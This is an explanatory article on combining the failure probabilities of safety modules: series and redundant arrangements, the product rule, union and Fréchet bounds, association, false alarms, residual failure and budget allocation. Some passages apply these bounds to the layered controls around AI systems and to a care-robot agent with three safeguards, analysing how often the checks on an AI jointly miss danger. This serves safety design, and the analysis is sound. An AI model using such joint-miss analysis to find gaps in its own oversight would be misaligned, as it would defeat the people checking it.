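# How the failure probabilities of safety modules combine into the failure probability of a system

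## Modules, failure probabilities and independence

Engineers who build a system out of several safety modules usually know something about how often each module fails, and they want to know how often the whole system will fail. The answer depends partly on whether the system needs every module to work or only one. Ten modules that each work 99% of the time make a system that works only about 90% of the time if it needs all ten (0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.904). Two checks that each miss 1% of dangerous cases seem to miss only 1 case in 10,000 between them if one catch is enough (0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001).

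Both answers come from multiplying probabilities, which is exact only if the modules fail independently. If the ten modules do not fail independently, the system still fails at most 10% of the time, only slightly more than the calculated 9.6%. Dependence can matter far more for the two checks. If they miss the same cases, the pair misses 1 in 100, a hundred times the calculated figure.

### Modules and their failures

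A module is a part of a system with its own task and its own way of failing. Examples include a temperature sensor, a backup brake, a program that screens messages, and a person who must approve a payment. Engineers also call such parts components, elements or channels.

A module fails when it does not do what the system requires of it. Ansys' *ISO 26262 Definitions*, a software maker's restatement of the vocabulary in the international safety standard for vehicle electronics, notes that performing a function as required is a stronger condition than performing it as specified, so an incorrect specification can cause a failure. For example, a sensor can match its drawing exactly and still fail because the drawing was wrong.

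The probability of failure also depends on the task and the surroundings. Carhart (1952), in *Reliability in Guided Missile Systems*, a paper for the RAND Corporation, defined reliability as the probability that a component or system performs its required function under operational conditions for a specified time. Carhart's example was a rocket motor whose thrust must stay within certain limits while it burns. Narrower limits or a longer burn will lower the same motor's reliability. Conditions can matter just as much. German forces fired the V-2 rocket in combat with a reliability of roughly 75%, but when Americans fired captured V-2s after the war, with German technical staff on hand, only 32 of 68 succeeded. A failure probability measured in one setting may therefore be wrong for another.

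Two measures of failure recur in this field. One is the *failure probability per demand*, the chance that a module fails on one occasion when the system needs it. The American Institute of Chemical Engineers (AIChE) calls this "probability of failure on demand" in its *CCPS Process Safety Glossary* and describes a demand as "an opportunity to act, and thus, to fail". This measure suits modules that wait for an event, such as a relief valve, or make separate decisions, such as a fraud check.

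The *failure rate* is the expected number of failures per unit of time, such as per flight hour, and it suits modules that run continuously. Formally, as Ansys also defines it, it is the probability density of failure at a given moment divided by the probability of having survived until then, which is the rate at which modules fail among those still working. Many calculations treat this rate as constant over a module's life. Electronics engineers often state it in FIT ("failures in time"), where one FIT is one failure in a billion hours.

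A figure such as "one in a million" is a safety claim only if its unit is given, such as per demand or per hour. Converting between these two units requires knowing how often demands arrive. A module that fails on 1% of demands and meets two demands an hour will fail 0.02 times an hour on average. A module that fails once in a million demands will fail about once a century if it meets 10,000 demands a year, and about once an hour if it meets a million an hour.

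### Series and redundant arrangements

A system in a *series arrangement* fails if any one module fails, while a system in a *redundant arrangement* fails only if all its modules, or a stated number of them, fail on the same occasion. Engineers often describe redundant arrangements by how many modules must keep working. For example, the handbook of the US standards institute NIST has a model for *n* identical components of which at least *r* must work. A module in a redundant arrangement is called a *layer*. When the layers are checks for danger, the key figure is the *joint miss rate*, the share of dangerous cases that every layer misses.

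Whether modules are in series or redundant depends on what makes the system fail, not on their physical position. The word "series" can mislead because it comes from electrical circuits. Suppose two inspectors examine the same parcels, one after the other. For catching bombs they are redundant, since a bomb gets through only if both miss it. For false alarms they are in series, since one mistaken objection is enough to stop a harmless parcel. An analyst therefore has to determine the arrangement separately for each kind of system failure.

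Most real systems mix the two. Carhart contrasted missiles, in which nearly every component was in series, with piloted aircraft, which carried standby components and a copilot. Carhart also pointed out that a standby component helps only if the device that switches it on is reliable. That switch is another module, and when the main component fails, both the switch and the standby must work.

### The product rule and its history

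The *product rule* is the practice of multiplying module probabilities to get a joint probability. For a series arrangement it reads

R(system) = R₁ × R₂ × … × Rₙ

where each R is the probability that one module works. Engineers often call this Lusser's law, after Robert Lusser, who worked on the German V-1 flying bomb during the Second World War.

Accounts differ on who found the rule. According to Høyland and Rausand (1994), in *A brief history of reliability*, the first ten V-1s all failed despite high-quality parts, either exploding on the launching pad or landing too soon in the English Channel. The missile group then called in Lusser, "a mathematician", as a consultant, and he quickly derived the rule. The US Department of Defense's *Electronic Reliability Design Handbook* (1998) instead credits Eric Pieruschka with the theory that if one element survives with probability 1/x, then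 *n* identical elements all survive with probability (1/x)ⁿ. It says the V-1 team built what was "probably the first reliability model" on that theory, and Lusser's name became attached to the general formula.

The two accounts are compatible if Pieruschka supplied the case of identical modules and Lusser the general one, but both were written half a century after the events. Both also wrongly place the V-1 under Wernher von Braun, whose group built the V-2. The V-1 was an air force weapon from the Fieseler aircraft company, where Lusser was a designer, so the description of him as a "consultant" is doubtful too. It seems safe to say that the rule came from German missile work and that both men contributed to it.

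By 1952 American missile engineers were using the rule to explain why their weapons failed so often. Carhart calculated that a missile with 50 components in series, each 99% reliable, works 60% of the time, and one with 300 such components works 5% of the time. The V-2 had about 30,000 parts. By the same rule, a missile that needed all of its 30,000 parts, each 99.99% reliable, would also work about 5% of the time.

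Carhart applied the same multiplication to redundancy. A guidance system with a reliability of 75% fails one time in four. If the missile carries a second one as a backup, it loses guidance only if both fail. Carhart calculated the probability of this as 1/4 × 1/4, or about 6%. The backup therefore raises reliability from 75% to 94% without any improvement in the components.

That passage does not mention independence, which is hard to believe in here because the second guidance system is a copy of the first and goes through the same heat and vibration in the same missile. Carhart had noted a few pages earlier that high temperatures in flight can make the performance of electron tubes vary far more than it does in laboratories, and so make guidance less reliable. If heat causes most of the failures, it will often disable both copies on the same flight. If the copies always fail together,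 the second one adds weight, but the pair still loses guidance one time in four, just as a single system does.

### Independence as a claim about joint failures

Two modules fail independently if knowing that one failed on an occasion does not change the probability that the other failed on it. In symbols, with A and B standing for the two failures, independence means that

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B).

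The left-hand side is the probability of a joint event, and the right-hand side does not determine it. For example, suppose two checks, A and B, examine the same 10,000 dangerous cases and each misses 100.

| How the misses fall | Both miss | Only A misses | Only B misses | Neither misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No misses in common | 0 | 100 | 100 | 9,800 |
| As independence predicts | 1 | 99 | 99 | 9,801 |
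| Half in common | 50 | 50 | 50 | 9,850 |
| All in common | 100 | 0 | 0 | 9,900 |

Checks A and B each catch 99% of the cases in every row, so the two scores alone are not enough to tell which row describes the pair. The joint miss rate could be anything from zero to 1%. Testing each check separately on a million cases would fix the two scores very precisely but leave the overlap in their misses unknown. To measure that overlap, a tester has to run both checks on the same cases and compare the results case by case. Even 10,000 cases are few for this purpose, because independence predicts only one joint miss, and the tester would often see none or two by chance.

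In *Dependence in probabilistic modeling, Dempster-Shafer theory, and probability bounds analysis*, a 2004 report for Sandia National Laboratories, Ferson, Nelsen and colleagues make the same argument with areas. They draw two events, with probabilities 0.29 and 0.22, as circles in a square, and slide the circles into five positions. The overlap is the probability that both events happen. It ranges from zero to 0.22, which it reaches when the smaller circle lies wholly inside the larger. The events are independent only when the overlap is 0.0638, the product of the two probabilities. Ferson and colleagues call the belief that analysts may ignore dependence altogether one of the "pernicious myths" of risk analysis, and they observe that even analysts who know better sometimes ignore dependence for lack of data.

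Modules that fail together more often than independence predicts have *positive dependence*, which makes redundant systems less reliable and series systems more reliable than independence predicts. By the counts in the table, a series system, which needs both A and B to succeed on every case, fails 199 times if the misses are independent but only 100 times if they all coincide, because each failed case then contains two misses. PTC's *Product Rule*, a help page for reliability software, describes two items of equal strength under the same load, where a load heavy enough to break one will probably break the other. If they always fail together, the pair is exactly as reliable as one item. For items that are 99% reliable, the product rule would give 98.01% for the series arrangement, which is too low, and 99.99% for the redundant one, which is too high.

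Multiplying the failure probabilities of three or more modules requires the modules to be independent as a group as well as in each pair. Let A and B each fail half the time, independently, and let C fail exactly when A and B both work or both fail. Any two of these modules fail together a quarter of the time, as the product rule predicts. But all three also fail together a quarter of the time, where the rule predicts an eighth.

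### Separate teams and separate hardware

Engineers often call two modules "independent" when different teams built them or when they use different sensors or power supplies. The product rule needs statistical independence, which is a different property. The vocabulary that Ansys restates defines independence as the absence of dependent failures that could violate a safety requirement, "or organizational separation of the parties performing an action". Two reviewers in different departments satisfy the second half of that definition even if they overlook all the same faults. A safety document can therefore correctly call two modules independent without giving any support for multiplying their failure probabilities.

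Chemical engineers define independence causally. For AIChE, an "approved independent safety layer" is one that the failure of another such layer cannot affect. This rules out one layer's failure causing another's, but layers can still fail together in other ways. ISO's *Road vehicles* (2018), the vocabulary of the vehicle standard, distinguishes a *cascading failure*, in which one element's failure causes another's, from a *common cause failure*, in which a single event or root cause directly makes several elements fail. A barrier between two modules can stop a cascading failure, but not an outside cause that affects both modules.

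One of the standard's examples is a system that compares two temperature sensors and switches to a safe state if they differ by 5 °C or more. If both sensors err in the same direction and their difference stays below 5 °C, the comparison does not detect the error. This can happen even if neither sensor has damaged the other and they come from different suppliers.

Ferson and colleagues list impact, manufacturing history, vibration, contamination, humidity, flooding and fire among the possible shared causes of failure. They cite an earlier handbook on fault trees, which reports that common cause failures can often dominate random hardware failures. They add that components designed to work independently may stop doing so in abnormal conditions such as a fire. This is a particular problem for safety modules because they are often needed in abnormal conditions, so two modules that are independent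 in ordinary operation can be strongly dependent when they are needed.

Separating modules is still useful. If two modules have separate power supplies, the loss of one supply does not disable both, and an engineer who can name the shared causes of failure that a design has removed has some evidence that joint failures will be rarer. Estimating how much rarer requires counts like those in the table. Separation also removes only the shared causes that somebody thought of. For software and human judgement, one of the hardest to remove is the input itself, because a case that is hard for one module may also be hard for another that has no part, supplier or author in common with it.

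## Calculating the system figure from the module figures

Suppose a system has *n* modules and module *i* fails with probability pᵢ on a given occasion, with every pᵢ stated in the same unit.

### Series arrangements and the union bound

If the modules of a series system fail independently, the product rule gives the probability that all of them work, and the system fails the rest of the time:

P(system fails) = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ)

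Ursini and Martins (2017) derive the formula in *Approximate Evaluation Method for the Probability of the Union of Independent Events* by treating "at least one module fails" as the opposite of "all modules work". For two modules that fail 10% and 30% of the time, the formula gives 1 − 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.37.

Adding the two probabilities gives 0.40 instead. The extra 0.03 comes from the occasions on which both modules fail, which the sum counts twice. A sum of failure probabilities may count an occasion several times but never leaves one out, so it cannot fall below the true figure. This is the *union bound*:

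P(system fails) ≤ p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ

The argument makes no use of independence, so the bound holds however the failures are related.

The bound is tight when the sum is small. For 100 modules that each fail with probability 0.0001, the sum is 0.01 and the independence formula gives 0.00995. A small sum S exceeds the independence formula's result by a fraction of about S/2, which is 0.5% when S is 0.01 and 5% when S is 0.1.

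As the sum approaches 1, it becomes useless as an upper bound, because every probability is at most 1. For twenty modules that each fail with probability 0.05, the sum is exactly 1, while the independence formula gives a system failure probability of 0.64. Ursini and Martins report an error of about 58% for 100 devices that each fail with probability 0.01, where the sum is again 1.

A sum of 1 can still be the correct failure probability. If no two of the twenty modules ever fail on the same occasion, each fails on a different twentieth of the occasions, so the system fails every time. The figure of 0.64 would then be too low.

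### Redundant arrangements and majority voting

Under independence, a redundant system that needs only one working layer has

P(system fails) = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

so three layers that each fail once in 100 demands fail together once in a million.

Often one working module is not enough, because the system cannot tell which one is working. If two altitude sensors disagree, either could be wrong. With three sensors the system can follow the majority, and it then fails only if at least two of them fail. If each fails independently with probability p, there are three ways for exactly two to fail, each with probability p²(1 − p), and one way for all three to fail, with probability p³. The total is

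3p²(1 − p) + p³ = 3p² − 2p³

At p = 0.01 the formula gives a failure probability of 0.000298. That is about 34 times lower than for a single module, but about three times higher than for a pair in which either module is enough. Voting helps only if the modules are right more often than wrong. At p = 0.5 the formula gives 0.5, the same as a single module, and at p = 0.6 it gives 0.648, which is worse.

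The vote counter is also a module, in series with the group. If the vote counter fails once in 1,000 demands, the whole system fails with probability 0.0013, and most of those failures come from the counter.

### How far dependence can move the figure

If an analyst knows only the modules' individual failure probabilities, the system figure can lie anywhere within certain limits, usually called the Fréchet limits. According to Platz (1982), in *Bounds for the probability of a union*, a report for a Danish nuclear research laboratory, George Boole derived these limits in the nineteenth century and Maurice Fréchet later showed that they are the best possible.

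For a series system they are

max pᵢ ≤ P(system fails) ≤ min(p₁ + … + pₙ, 1)

The lower limit holds because the system fails whenever the worst module fails. The system's failure probability equals this limit when the other modules fail only when the worst one does. Yang, Alajaji and Takahara (2017), in *A Short Survey on Bounding the Union Probability using Partial Information*, point out that neither limit can be improved without information about joint failures.

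The failure probability of a series system lies between the largest module probability and the sum of all *n* module probabilities. The sum is at most *n* times the largest, so wrongly assuming independence puts the calculated figure off by at most a factor of *n*. An error close to that size can only be an overestimate, which is on the safe side. If the calculated figure is too low, the true figure is at most 1.58 times as high. Because 1 − p is at most e^(−p), the independent figure is at least 1 − e^(−S), where S is the sum. The true figure is at most S or 1, whichever is smaller. The ratio of these two bounds is largest at S = 1, where it equals 1/(1 − e⁻¹) ≈ 1.58.

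For a redundant system the limits are

max(0, p₁ + … + pₙ − (n − 1)) ≤ P(system fails) ≤ min pᵢ

The upper limit holds because the layers cannot all fail together more often than the best layer fails. If two layers each have a failure probability of 0.001, the product is one in a million, but they may fail together as often as once in 1,000 demands, which is a thousand times worse. A third layer at 0.001 reduces the product to one in a billion, and each further layer divides it by another 1,000, but the worst case that the individual figures allow stays at one in 1,000.

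A system that uses two-out-of-three voting can be less reliable than one of its own modules. Salako (2025), in *Constructive Proofs of Generalized Boole–Fréchet Bounds*, derives the limits on failure probability for any system that fails when at least *k* of its *n* modules fail. For two-out-of-three voting, if each module has the same small failure probability p, the system's highest possible failure probability is 1.5p. Suppose each module fails on 10 of 1,000 occasions, which makes 30 module failures in all. If these always come in pairs, with five occasions for each of the three pairs, the majority is wrong on 15 occasions. If all three modules always failed together, the majority would be wrong on only 10.

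Here are the figures for modules that each fail with probability 0.001.

| Arrangement | Lowest possible | If independent | Highest possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two in series | 0.001 | 0.001999 | 0.002 |
| Two redundant layers | 0 | 0.000001 | 0.001 |
| Three with majority voting | 0 | 0.000002998 | 0.0015 |

*R-BED* (Srivastava, 2026), a proposed method for deciding whether to deploy AI systems, applies the limits for redundant modules to the controls around such a system. If one control fails 10% of the time and another fails 20% of the time, both fail together between 0% and 10% of the time. Multiplying the two rates gives 2%, which is correct only if the failures are independent. Srivastava's rule is to use the range unless someone has demonstrated independence.

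Another approach still multiplies the modules' failure probabilities but allows for some dependence between failures. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua take it in *On the Sample Complexity of End-to-end Training vs. Semantic Abstraction Training* (2016), a paper from the driver-assistance company Mobileye. They call a failure *c-approximately independent* of others if its probability is multiplied by at most c when the others occur. The probability that all T layers fail is then at most cᵀ times the product of their individual failure probabilities. For three layers that each fail with probability one in a million, and c = 1.1, the bound is about 1.3 × 10⁻¹⁸.

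The strength of that bound depends almost entirely on the choice of c. For a failure with probability one in a million, c could be anything up to a million. A value of 1.1 means that the failure of two layers raises the third's failure probability by no more than 10%. Suppose a shared cause, such as a power fault, disables all three layers once in a billion demands. The layers' individual scores would not visibly change, but the probability of all three failing together would be hundreds of millions of times the calculated bound.

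### Positive dependence in series and redundant systems

The limits allow dependence in either direction, but shared causes usually make it positive. Positive dependence makes a series system of two modules less likely to fail than if the modules failed independently, and a redundant system of two modules more likely to fail. Extending this result to more modules requires a stricter definition of positive dependence, which *A Multivariate Notion of Association, with a Reliability Application* (Esary, Proschan and Walkup, 1966) provides.

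Let Xᵢ be 1 if module *i* works and 0 if it fails. The modules are *associated* if

Cov[F(X₁, …, Xₙ), G(X₁, …, Xₙ)] ≥ 0

for every pair of functions F and G that never decrease when a failed module starts working. The covariance, Cov, is the average of the product of two quantities minus the product of their averages, and it is negative when one tends to be high while the other is low. Association therefore means that no two measures of the system's health, if both can only improve as modules recover, tend to move in opposite directions.

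The proof of the main result is short. Take F to be X₁ and G to be the product X₂X₃…Xₙ, which is 1 only if all the other modules work. A nonnegative covariance then means that

P(all work) ≥ P(module 1 works) × P(all the others work)

Repeating the step for the remaining modules leads to

P(all work) ≥ (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ)

Esary and colleagues also show that if the Xᵢ are associated, so are the failure indicators 1 − Xᵢ. The same argument then yields

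P(all fail) ≥ p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

If the modules are associated, the failure probability of a series system is at most the value given by the independence formula, and that of a redundant system is at least the product of the modules' failure probabilities.

Association is often plausible for physical modules. Esary and colleagues prove that independent quantities are associated, and that quantities which only increase with associated quantities are also associated. Suppose each module works as long as its own heat tolerance exceeds the temperature in a shared cabinet, and the tolerances and the temperature vary independently. Every module does better with a higher tolerance and a cooler cabinet, so the modules are associated. The reasoning fails if the shared cause harms one module and helps another, as when cold weather weakens one sensor's battery and reduces another's electrical noise.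 *Use of copula functions in error assessment* (2025) notes that, for arbitrary dependence, no general rule determines whether the dependent or the independent version of a system is more reliable.

Checking the modules in pairs is not enough to establish association. In the earlier example where C fails exactly when A and B both work or both fail, every pair is independent. Yet a series system of the three always fails, because C fails whenever A and B both work. The independence formula gives a failure probability of only 7/8.

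The result also helps with systems that mix the two arrangements. An analyst lists the *minimal cut sets*, the smallest groups of modules whose joint failure makes the system fail. In two-out-of-three voting, these are the three pairs of modules. The system fails if every module in at least one set fails, so the sets behave like modules in series, and each set is a redundant arrangement. The usual calculation multiplies the modules' failure probabilities within each set and adds the products.

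Platz works through a system with ten minimal cut sets of two to four failures each, where the individual failures are independent and each has probability 0.1. The exact probability of system failure is 0.0580. Adding the probabilities of the sets gives 0.0631, and applying the series formula as if the sets were independent gives 0.0614. The sets are not independent, because several share modules, but this overlap makes them associated, so 0.0614 is still an upper bound.

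Dependence within a set is much more dangerous. Six of Platz's sets contain two failures, and the calculation gives each of these sets a probability of 0.01. If the two failures in one of these sets always occurred together, that set alone would make the system fail with a probability of 0.1, which is more than the calculated figure for all ten sets combined.

### False alarms

When any one layer can stop an action, as with the two parcel inspectors, the layers are redundant for catching dangerous actions, because a dangerous action gets through only if every layer misses it. They are in series for false alarms, because one layer's false alarm is enough to stop a harmless action. The layers' miss probabilities therefore multiply, and their false alarm probabilities roughly add. The table assumes that the layers' errors are independent and that each layer misses 10% of dangerous actions and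 stops 1% of harmless ones.

| Layers | Joint miss rate | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 1% |
| 2 | 1% | 1.99% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 2.97% |
| 5 | 0.001% | 4.90% |

The false alarm rates in the table rise slowly, but they apply to harmless actions, which usually far outnumber dangerous ones. If 100 actions in a million are dangerous, a single layer catches 90 of them and stops about 10,000 harmless actions. Three layers catch nearly all 100 and stop about 29,700 harmless ones. The second and third layers therefore catch about 10 more dangerous actions but add almost 20,000 false alarms.

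The trade-off is less certain when the layers' errors are dependent. The Fréchet limits put the false alarm rate of the three layers between 1% and 3% and their joint miss rate between 0% and 10%. In the worst case, an operator who adds two layers triples the false alarms without catching anything more.

A majority vote has a lower miss rate and a lower false alarm rate than a single layer. If two of the three layers must object before the system stops an action, and their errors are independent, the miss rate is 2.8% and the false alarm rate is about 0.03%. But the miss rate is 28 times what it would be if any one layer could stop the action, so the choice of rule depends on how much worse a miss is than a false alarm.

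### Residual failure

All these formulas assume that a system fails only when one of its modules fails. In practice, a system can fail even when every module meets its specification. This is called *residual failure*. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua include it in Lemma 2, a bound for a self-driving system whose modules have tasks such as preventing collisions with other vehicles or with pedestrians.

Write gⱼ for the failure of module *j*, h for a failure of the system, and W for the event that all *k* modules work. The lemma states that if P(W) is at least 1/2, then

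P(h) ≤ 2[P(g₁) + … + P(gₖ)] + P(h | W)

where P(h | W) is the probability that the system fails given that every module works.

The proof starts by splitting the system's failures according to whether module 1 fails:

P(h) = P(g₁)P(h | g₁) + P(not g₁)P(h | not g₁) ≤ P(g₁) + P(h | not g₁)

The inequality holds because it only replaces two probabilities, P(h | g₁) and P(not g₁), with 1. Splitting the last term in the same way by module 2, then by module 3 and so on, gives

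P(h) ≤ P(g₁) + P(g₂ | 1 works) + … + P(gₖ | 1 to k − 1 work) + P(h | W)

It remains to deal with the conditions in the middle terms. For any events A and B, P(A | B) = P(A and B)/P(B), which is at most P(A)/P(B). Here B is the event that some of the modules work. That is at least as probable as all of them working, so P(B) is at least 1/2, and each term is at most 2P(gⱼ). This completes the proof. (The paper's prose describes the assumption differently, as a limit of 1/2 on the system's failure probability when all modules work, but the proof needs the version in the lemma.)

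In fact the bound needs neither the factor of 2 nor the assumption. Every system failure happens either when some module has failed or when none has. The first case has probability at most P(g₁) + … + P(gₖ), by the union bound. The second has probability P(W)P(h | W), which is at most P(h | W). Therefore

P(h) ≤ P(g₁) + … + P(gₖ) + P(h | W)

as long as P(W) is above zero. This version is the union bound with one more term, and it holds under any dependence among the modules.

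Reliability targets for modules don't control that extra term, because they limit how often modules fail, and P(h | W) covers only occasions on which no module fails. Suppose ten modules each fail once in a million demands and P(h | W) is one in 10,000. The bound is then 0.00011. Making every module ten times more reliable reduces it only to 0.000101, and even with perfect modules the system would still fail once in 10,000 demands.

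Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua assume that residual failures "beyond our control", such as a sudden tyre explosion, have a probability close enough to zero. That assumption is easier to accept for burst tyres than for gaps in the design. If one module handles vehicles and another handles pedestrians, a mattress on the road may be neither module's task, and the car can hit it while both work as specified. Engineers can add a module for loose objects with its own target, but only if they have thought of such objects.

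### A worked example with three safeguards

*A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (Bensalem, Dong and colleagues, 2026) applies several of these formulas to an AI agent, a program in which a language model plans and carries out actions. The agent controls a robot in a home for elderly people, and a caregiver asks it to visit three rooms, check on the residents and bring water if needed. The first of three safeguards checks the plan against the caregiver's request and the home's rules. The second checks whether the robot is approved for the conditions in the building, and the third prevents collisions and excessive force while the robot moves.

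Bensalem and colleagues call the safeguards layers, but they count the system as safe only if all three work. If the first safeguard approves a forbidden plan, the third cannot make up for it. The safeguards are therefore modules in series, in the terms used here. The paper's illustrative success probabilities are 0.95, 0.90 and 0.92, so the failure probabilities are 0.05, 0.10 and 0.08. The example also assumes that each pair of modules fails together on 2% of tasks and that all three fail together on 0.4%.

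| Calculation | Probability that the system is safe | Status |
|---|---|---|
| 1 − (0.05 + 0.10 + 0.08) | 0.770 | Floor under any dependence |
| 0.95 × 0.90 × 0.92 | 0.787 | Exact if independent |
| 0.770 + two pairwise co-failures | 0.810 | Floor given the pairs |
| 0.770 + three pairwise co-failures − 0.004 | 0.826 | Exact given all joint failures |
| 0.770 + three pairwise co-failures | 0.830 | Ceiling given the pairs |
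| Smallest of the three | 0.900 | Ceiling under any dependence |

The union bound gives a floor of 0.770, only 0.017 below the product, so assuming independence makes little difference in this series system.

Bensalem and colleagues mistakenly present 0.830 as a lower bound on safety, although their exact figure is 0.826. Summing the modules' failure probabilities counts a task with two failures twice, and subtracting the pairwise co-failures corrects this. But a task on which all three modules fail belongs to three pairs, so it is counted three times and subtracted three times, which leaves it out of the failure total. The result therefore overstates safety unless triple failures never happen.

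A valid floor on the system's safety adds back the joint failures of only two of the three pairs. Platz proves the general rule by counting each failed task once. The first module fails on 5% of tasks. The second fails on 10%, but the first also fails on 2% of tasks in that group, so the second adds 10% − 2% = 8%. The third fails on 8%, including 2% on which the second also fails, so it adds at most 8% − 2% = 6%. The system therefore fails on at most 19% of tasks and is safe on at least 81%.

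For *n* modules, the rule allows *n* − 1 pairs, which must link all the modules without forming a loop. According to *Tight Probability Bounds with Pairwise Independence* (2020), the best choice of pairs gives the tightest possible limit when an analyst has only minimum values for the pairwise co-failure probabilities. The rule can help a lot when the union bound exceeds 1 and is therefore useless. In one of Platz's examples, ten probabilities add up to 1.41, and subtracting the joint probabilities of the best nine pairs lowers the limit to 0.918.

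Bensalem and colleagues also calculate safety with the *chain rule*, which multiplies the probability that the first module works by the probability that the second works given that the first did, and by the probability that the third works given that both did. The rule is exact under any dependence between the modules. The paper's values give 0.95 × 0.94 × 0.96 = 0.857, which is above the ceiling of 0.830, so the inputs must conflict. For the second module to work on 94% of the tasks where the first works, the two would have to fail together on 4.3% of all tasks, but the example assumes 2%. With conditional probabilities that match the assumed co-failures, the chain rule gives 0.826 again.

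A related warning in the paper is also doubtful. The paper says that a higher co-failure rate makes the pairwise bound look better while the true risk increases. That would be right for redundant layers, but in a series system whose modules keep the same individual failure probabilities, more overlap between pairs generally leaves fewer tasks on which any module fails, so the true risk tends to fall. The warning makes sense if the cause of the overlap, such as a flaw in a language model that several modules use, also makes each module fail more often.

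These figures also don't measure whether the robot is useful. Bensalem and colleagues acknowledge that a cautious enough safeguard could block every action and still satisfy its safety guarantee.

The example also shows how much a single weak module matters in a series system. If failing sensors lower the second module's success probability from 0.90 to 0.75, the floor on the system's success probability falls from 0.77 to 0.62. Raising the other two modules to 0.99 brings the floor back only to 0.73, and even if both were perfect, the system's success probability could not exceed 0.75.

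## Dividing a system target among the modules

Designers usually know how often the system may fail and must work backwards to decide how often each module may fail.

### Equal shares

Suppose a series system may fail on at most a share ε of demands. If all *n* modules have the same target p and fail independently, the system works with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 1 − ε and solving for p gives

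p = 1 − (1 − ε)^(1/n) ≈ ε/n

For a system target of 1%, the targets are as follows.

| Modules | Exact equal split | ε/n |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5013% | 0.5% |
| 10 | 0.1005% | 0.1% |
| 100 | 0.01005% | 0.01% |
| 1,000 | 0.001005% | 0.001% |

The approximation ε/n is a better target for each module than the exact split. By the union bound, if each of the n modules meets it, the system's failure probability is at most ε, even if the modules' failures are dependent. The exact split doesn't guarantee this. For ten modules and a system target of 1%, it allows each module to fail 0.10045% of the time, and if no two modules ever fail on the same occasion, the system fails 1.0045% of the time. The approximation gives 0.1% per module, which is only about half a percent stricter in relative terms.

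Dividing a target among redundant layers, however, requires assuming some degree of independence. If three layers may fail together at most once in a million demands, the product rule allows each to fail on 1% of demands. But the layers could fail together as often as the most reliable one fails, so the target is guaranteed under any dependence only if one layer meets it alone.

### When one module is weak

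If ten modules in series share a system target of 1% equally, each may fail on 0.1% of demands. If one of them fails on 0.9%, the other nine must share the remaining 0.1%, so each may fail on only about 0.011%, one-ninth as often as before. If the weak module fails on 1%, it uses up the whole 1% allowed for the system. If it fails on 2%, the system cannot meet the target even if the other nine are perfect, because a series system fails at least as often as its worst module.

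The remaining options are to improve the weak module, redesign the system so that it no longer needs that module, accept a looser target, or add a backup. If the backup also failed on 2% of demands, independently of the main module, both would fail on 0.04% of demands. To keep the pair within its 0.1% share, the backup can fail on at most 5% of the demands on which the main module fails. Engineers should specify and test this conditional probability, because the backup's overall failure probability does not determine it.

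### Shares weighted by cost

Equal shares are rarely the cheapest, because some modules are harder to improve than others. Suppose it costs cᵢ to divide module *i*'s failure probability by e (about 2.718), however low that probability already is. Reducing it from a starting value qᵢ to pᵢ then costs cᵢ ln(qᵢ/pᵢ), and the designer wants to minimise

c₁ ln(q₁/p₁) + … + cₙ ln(qₙ/pₙ)

while keeping p₁ + … + pₙ equal to the budget B.

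Lowering pᵢ by a small amount δ costs about cᵢδ/pᵢ. If cᵢ/pᵢ differs between two modules, the designer can save money by tightening the target with the lower ratio and loosening the other by the same amount, which leaves the sum unchanged. At the cheapest split, cᵢ/pᵢ must therefore be the same for every module, so each module's share is proportional to its cost:

pᵢ = B × cᵢ/(c₁ + … + cₙ)

With costs of 1, 1 and 8 and a budget of 0.001, the targets are 0.0001, 0.0001 and 0.0008. If all three modules start at a failure probability of 0.01, this split costs 29.4 units and the equal split costs 34.0.

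The formula can give a module a target looser than the failure probability it already achieves. If the third module in the example already fails on 0.0003 of demands, the designer keeps that figure and divides the remaining 0.0007 equally between the first two modules, giving each a target of 0.00035.

Constant costs are also a simplification. The first improvements to a module often cost less than later ones, and cᵢ should then be the cost of the next reduction from the module's current failure probability. The designer then has to repeat the calculation as the work proceeds.

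The formula treats all failures as equally bad. If a failure of module *i* causes harm hᵢ, and the budget limits the expected harm, then by the same reasoning hᵢpᵢ should be proportional to cᵢ. If two modules cost the same to improve, but one causes ten times as much harm when it fails, its target failure probability should be one tenth of the other's.

### A reserve for residual failure

The modules cannot have the whole budget, because the system can fail even when all of them work. If *r* is the reserve for such residual failures, the module targets must satisfy

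p₁ + … + pₙ ≤ ε − r

A reserve of 0.0002 from a system target of 0.001 leaves 0.0008 for the modules. The cost-weighted targets in the example then fall to 0.00008, 0.00008 and 0.00064.

The size of the reserve needs evidence, because setting a reserve does not make residual failures that rare. One source of evidence is the record of a similar system. If every module had met its specification in a fifth of past incidents, a fifth of the budget is a reasonable first guess for the reserve. But that proportion will not stay fixed. Suppose a system has 100 incidents a year, 80 from module failures and 20 from gaps in the design. If engineers make every module ten times more reliable and leave the gaps alone, 28 incidents remain, and the gaps cause 71% of them.

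In *Difference between software reliability and astrology*, a discussion on a mailing list for safety engineers, Koopman (2024) similarly wrote that once the target for an aircraft is low enough, failures that nobody anticipated in the design are likely to dominate. A very strict system target therefore needs a larger share in reserve than a loose one.

### How aviation arrived at 10⁻⁹ per flight hour

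A well-known target in safety engineering is that a catastrophic failure condition in a large aircraft should have a probability of about 10⁻⁹ (one in a billion) per flight hour. A *failure condition* is a state of the aircraft, such as the loss of all cockpit displays in cloud, and several combinations of module failures may cause it. It is *catastrophic* if it would kill two or more people, usually with the loss of the aircraft.

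The figure came from dividing up an allowed accident rate. An appendix to the US Federal Aviation Administration's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), which gives guidance on certifying large aircraft, traces it to the British Civil Aviation Authority's work on Concorde in the 1960s. The British authority took the accident record to show about one severe accident per million flight hours, and estimated that roughly 10% of those accidents came from hazards in the design of aircraft systems. All such hazards together should therefore cause less than one severe accident per ten million flight hours, a rate of 10⁻⁷ per hour.

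The Concorde standard stopped there. It set no number for an individual catastrophic condition, because its designers were to make sure that no single failure, however improbable, could cause one. But checking the total meant analysing every hazard and adding up the results, which the authority found onerous and somewhat impractical. For its later general requirements, it assumed that an aircraft had no more than 100 catastrophic failure conditions arising from its systems, and gave each an equal share:

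10⁻⁶ × 10% ÷ 100 = 10⁻⁹ per flight hour

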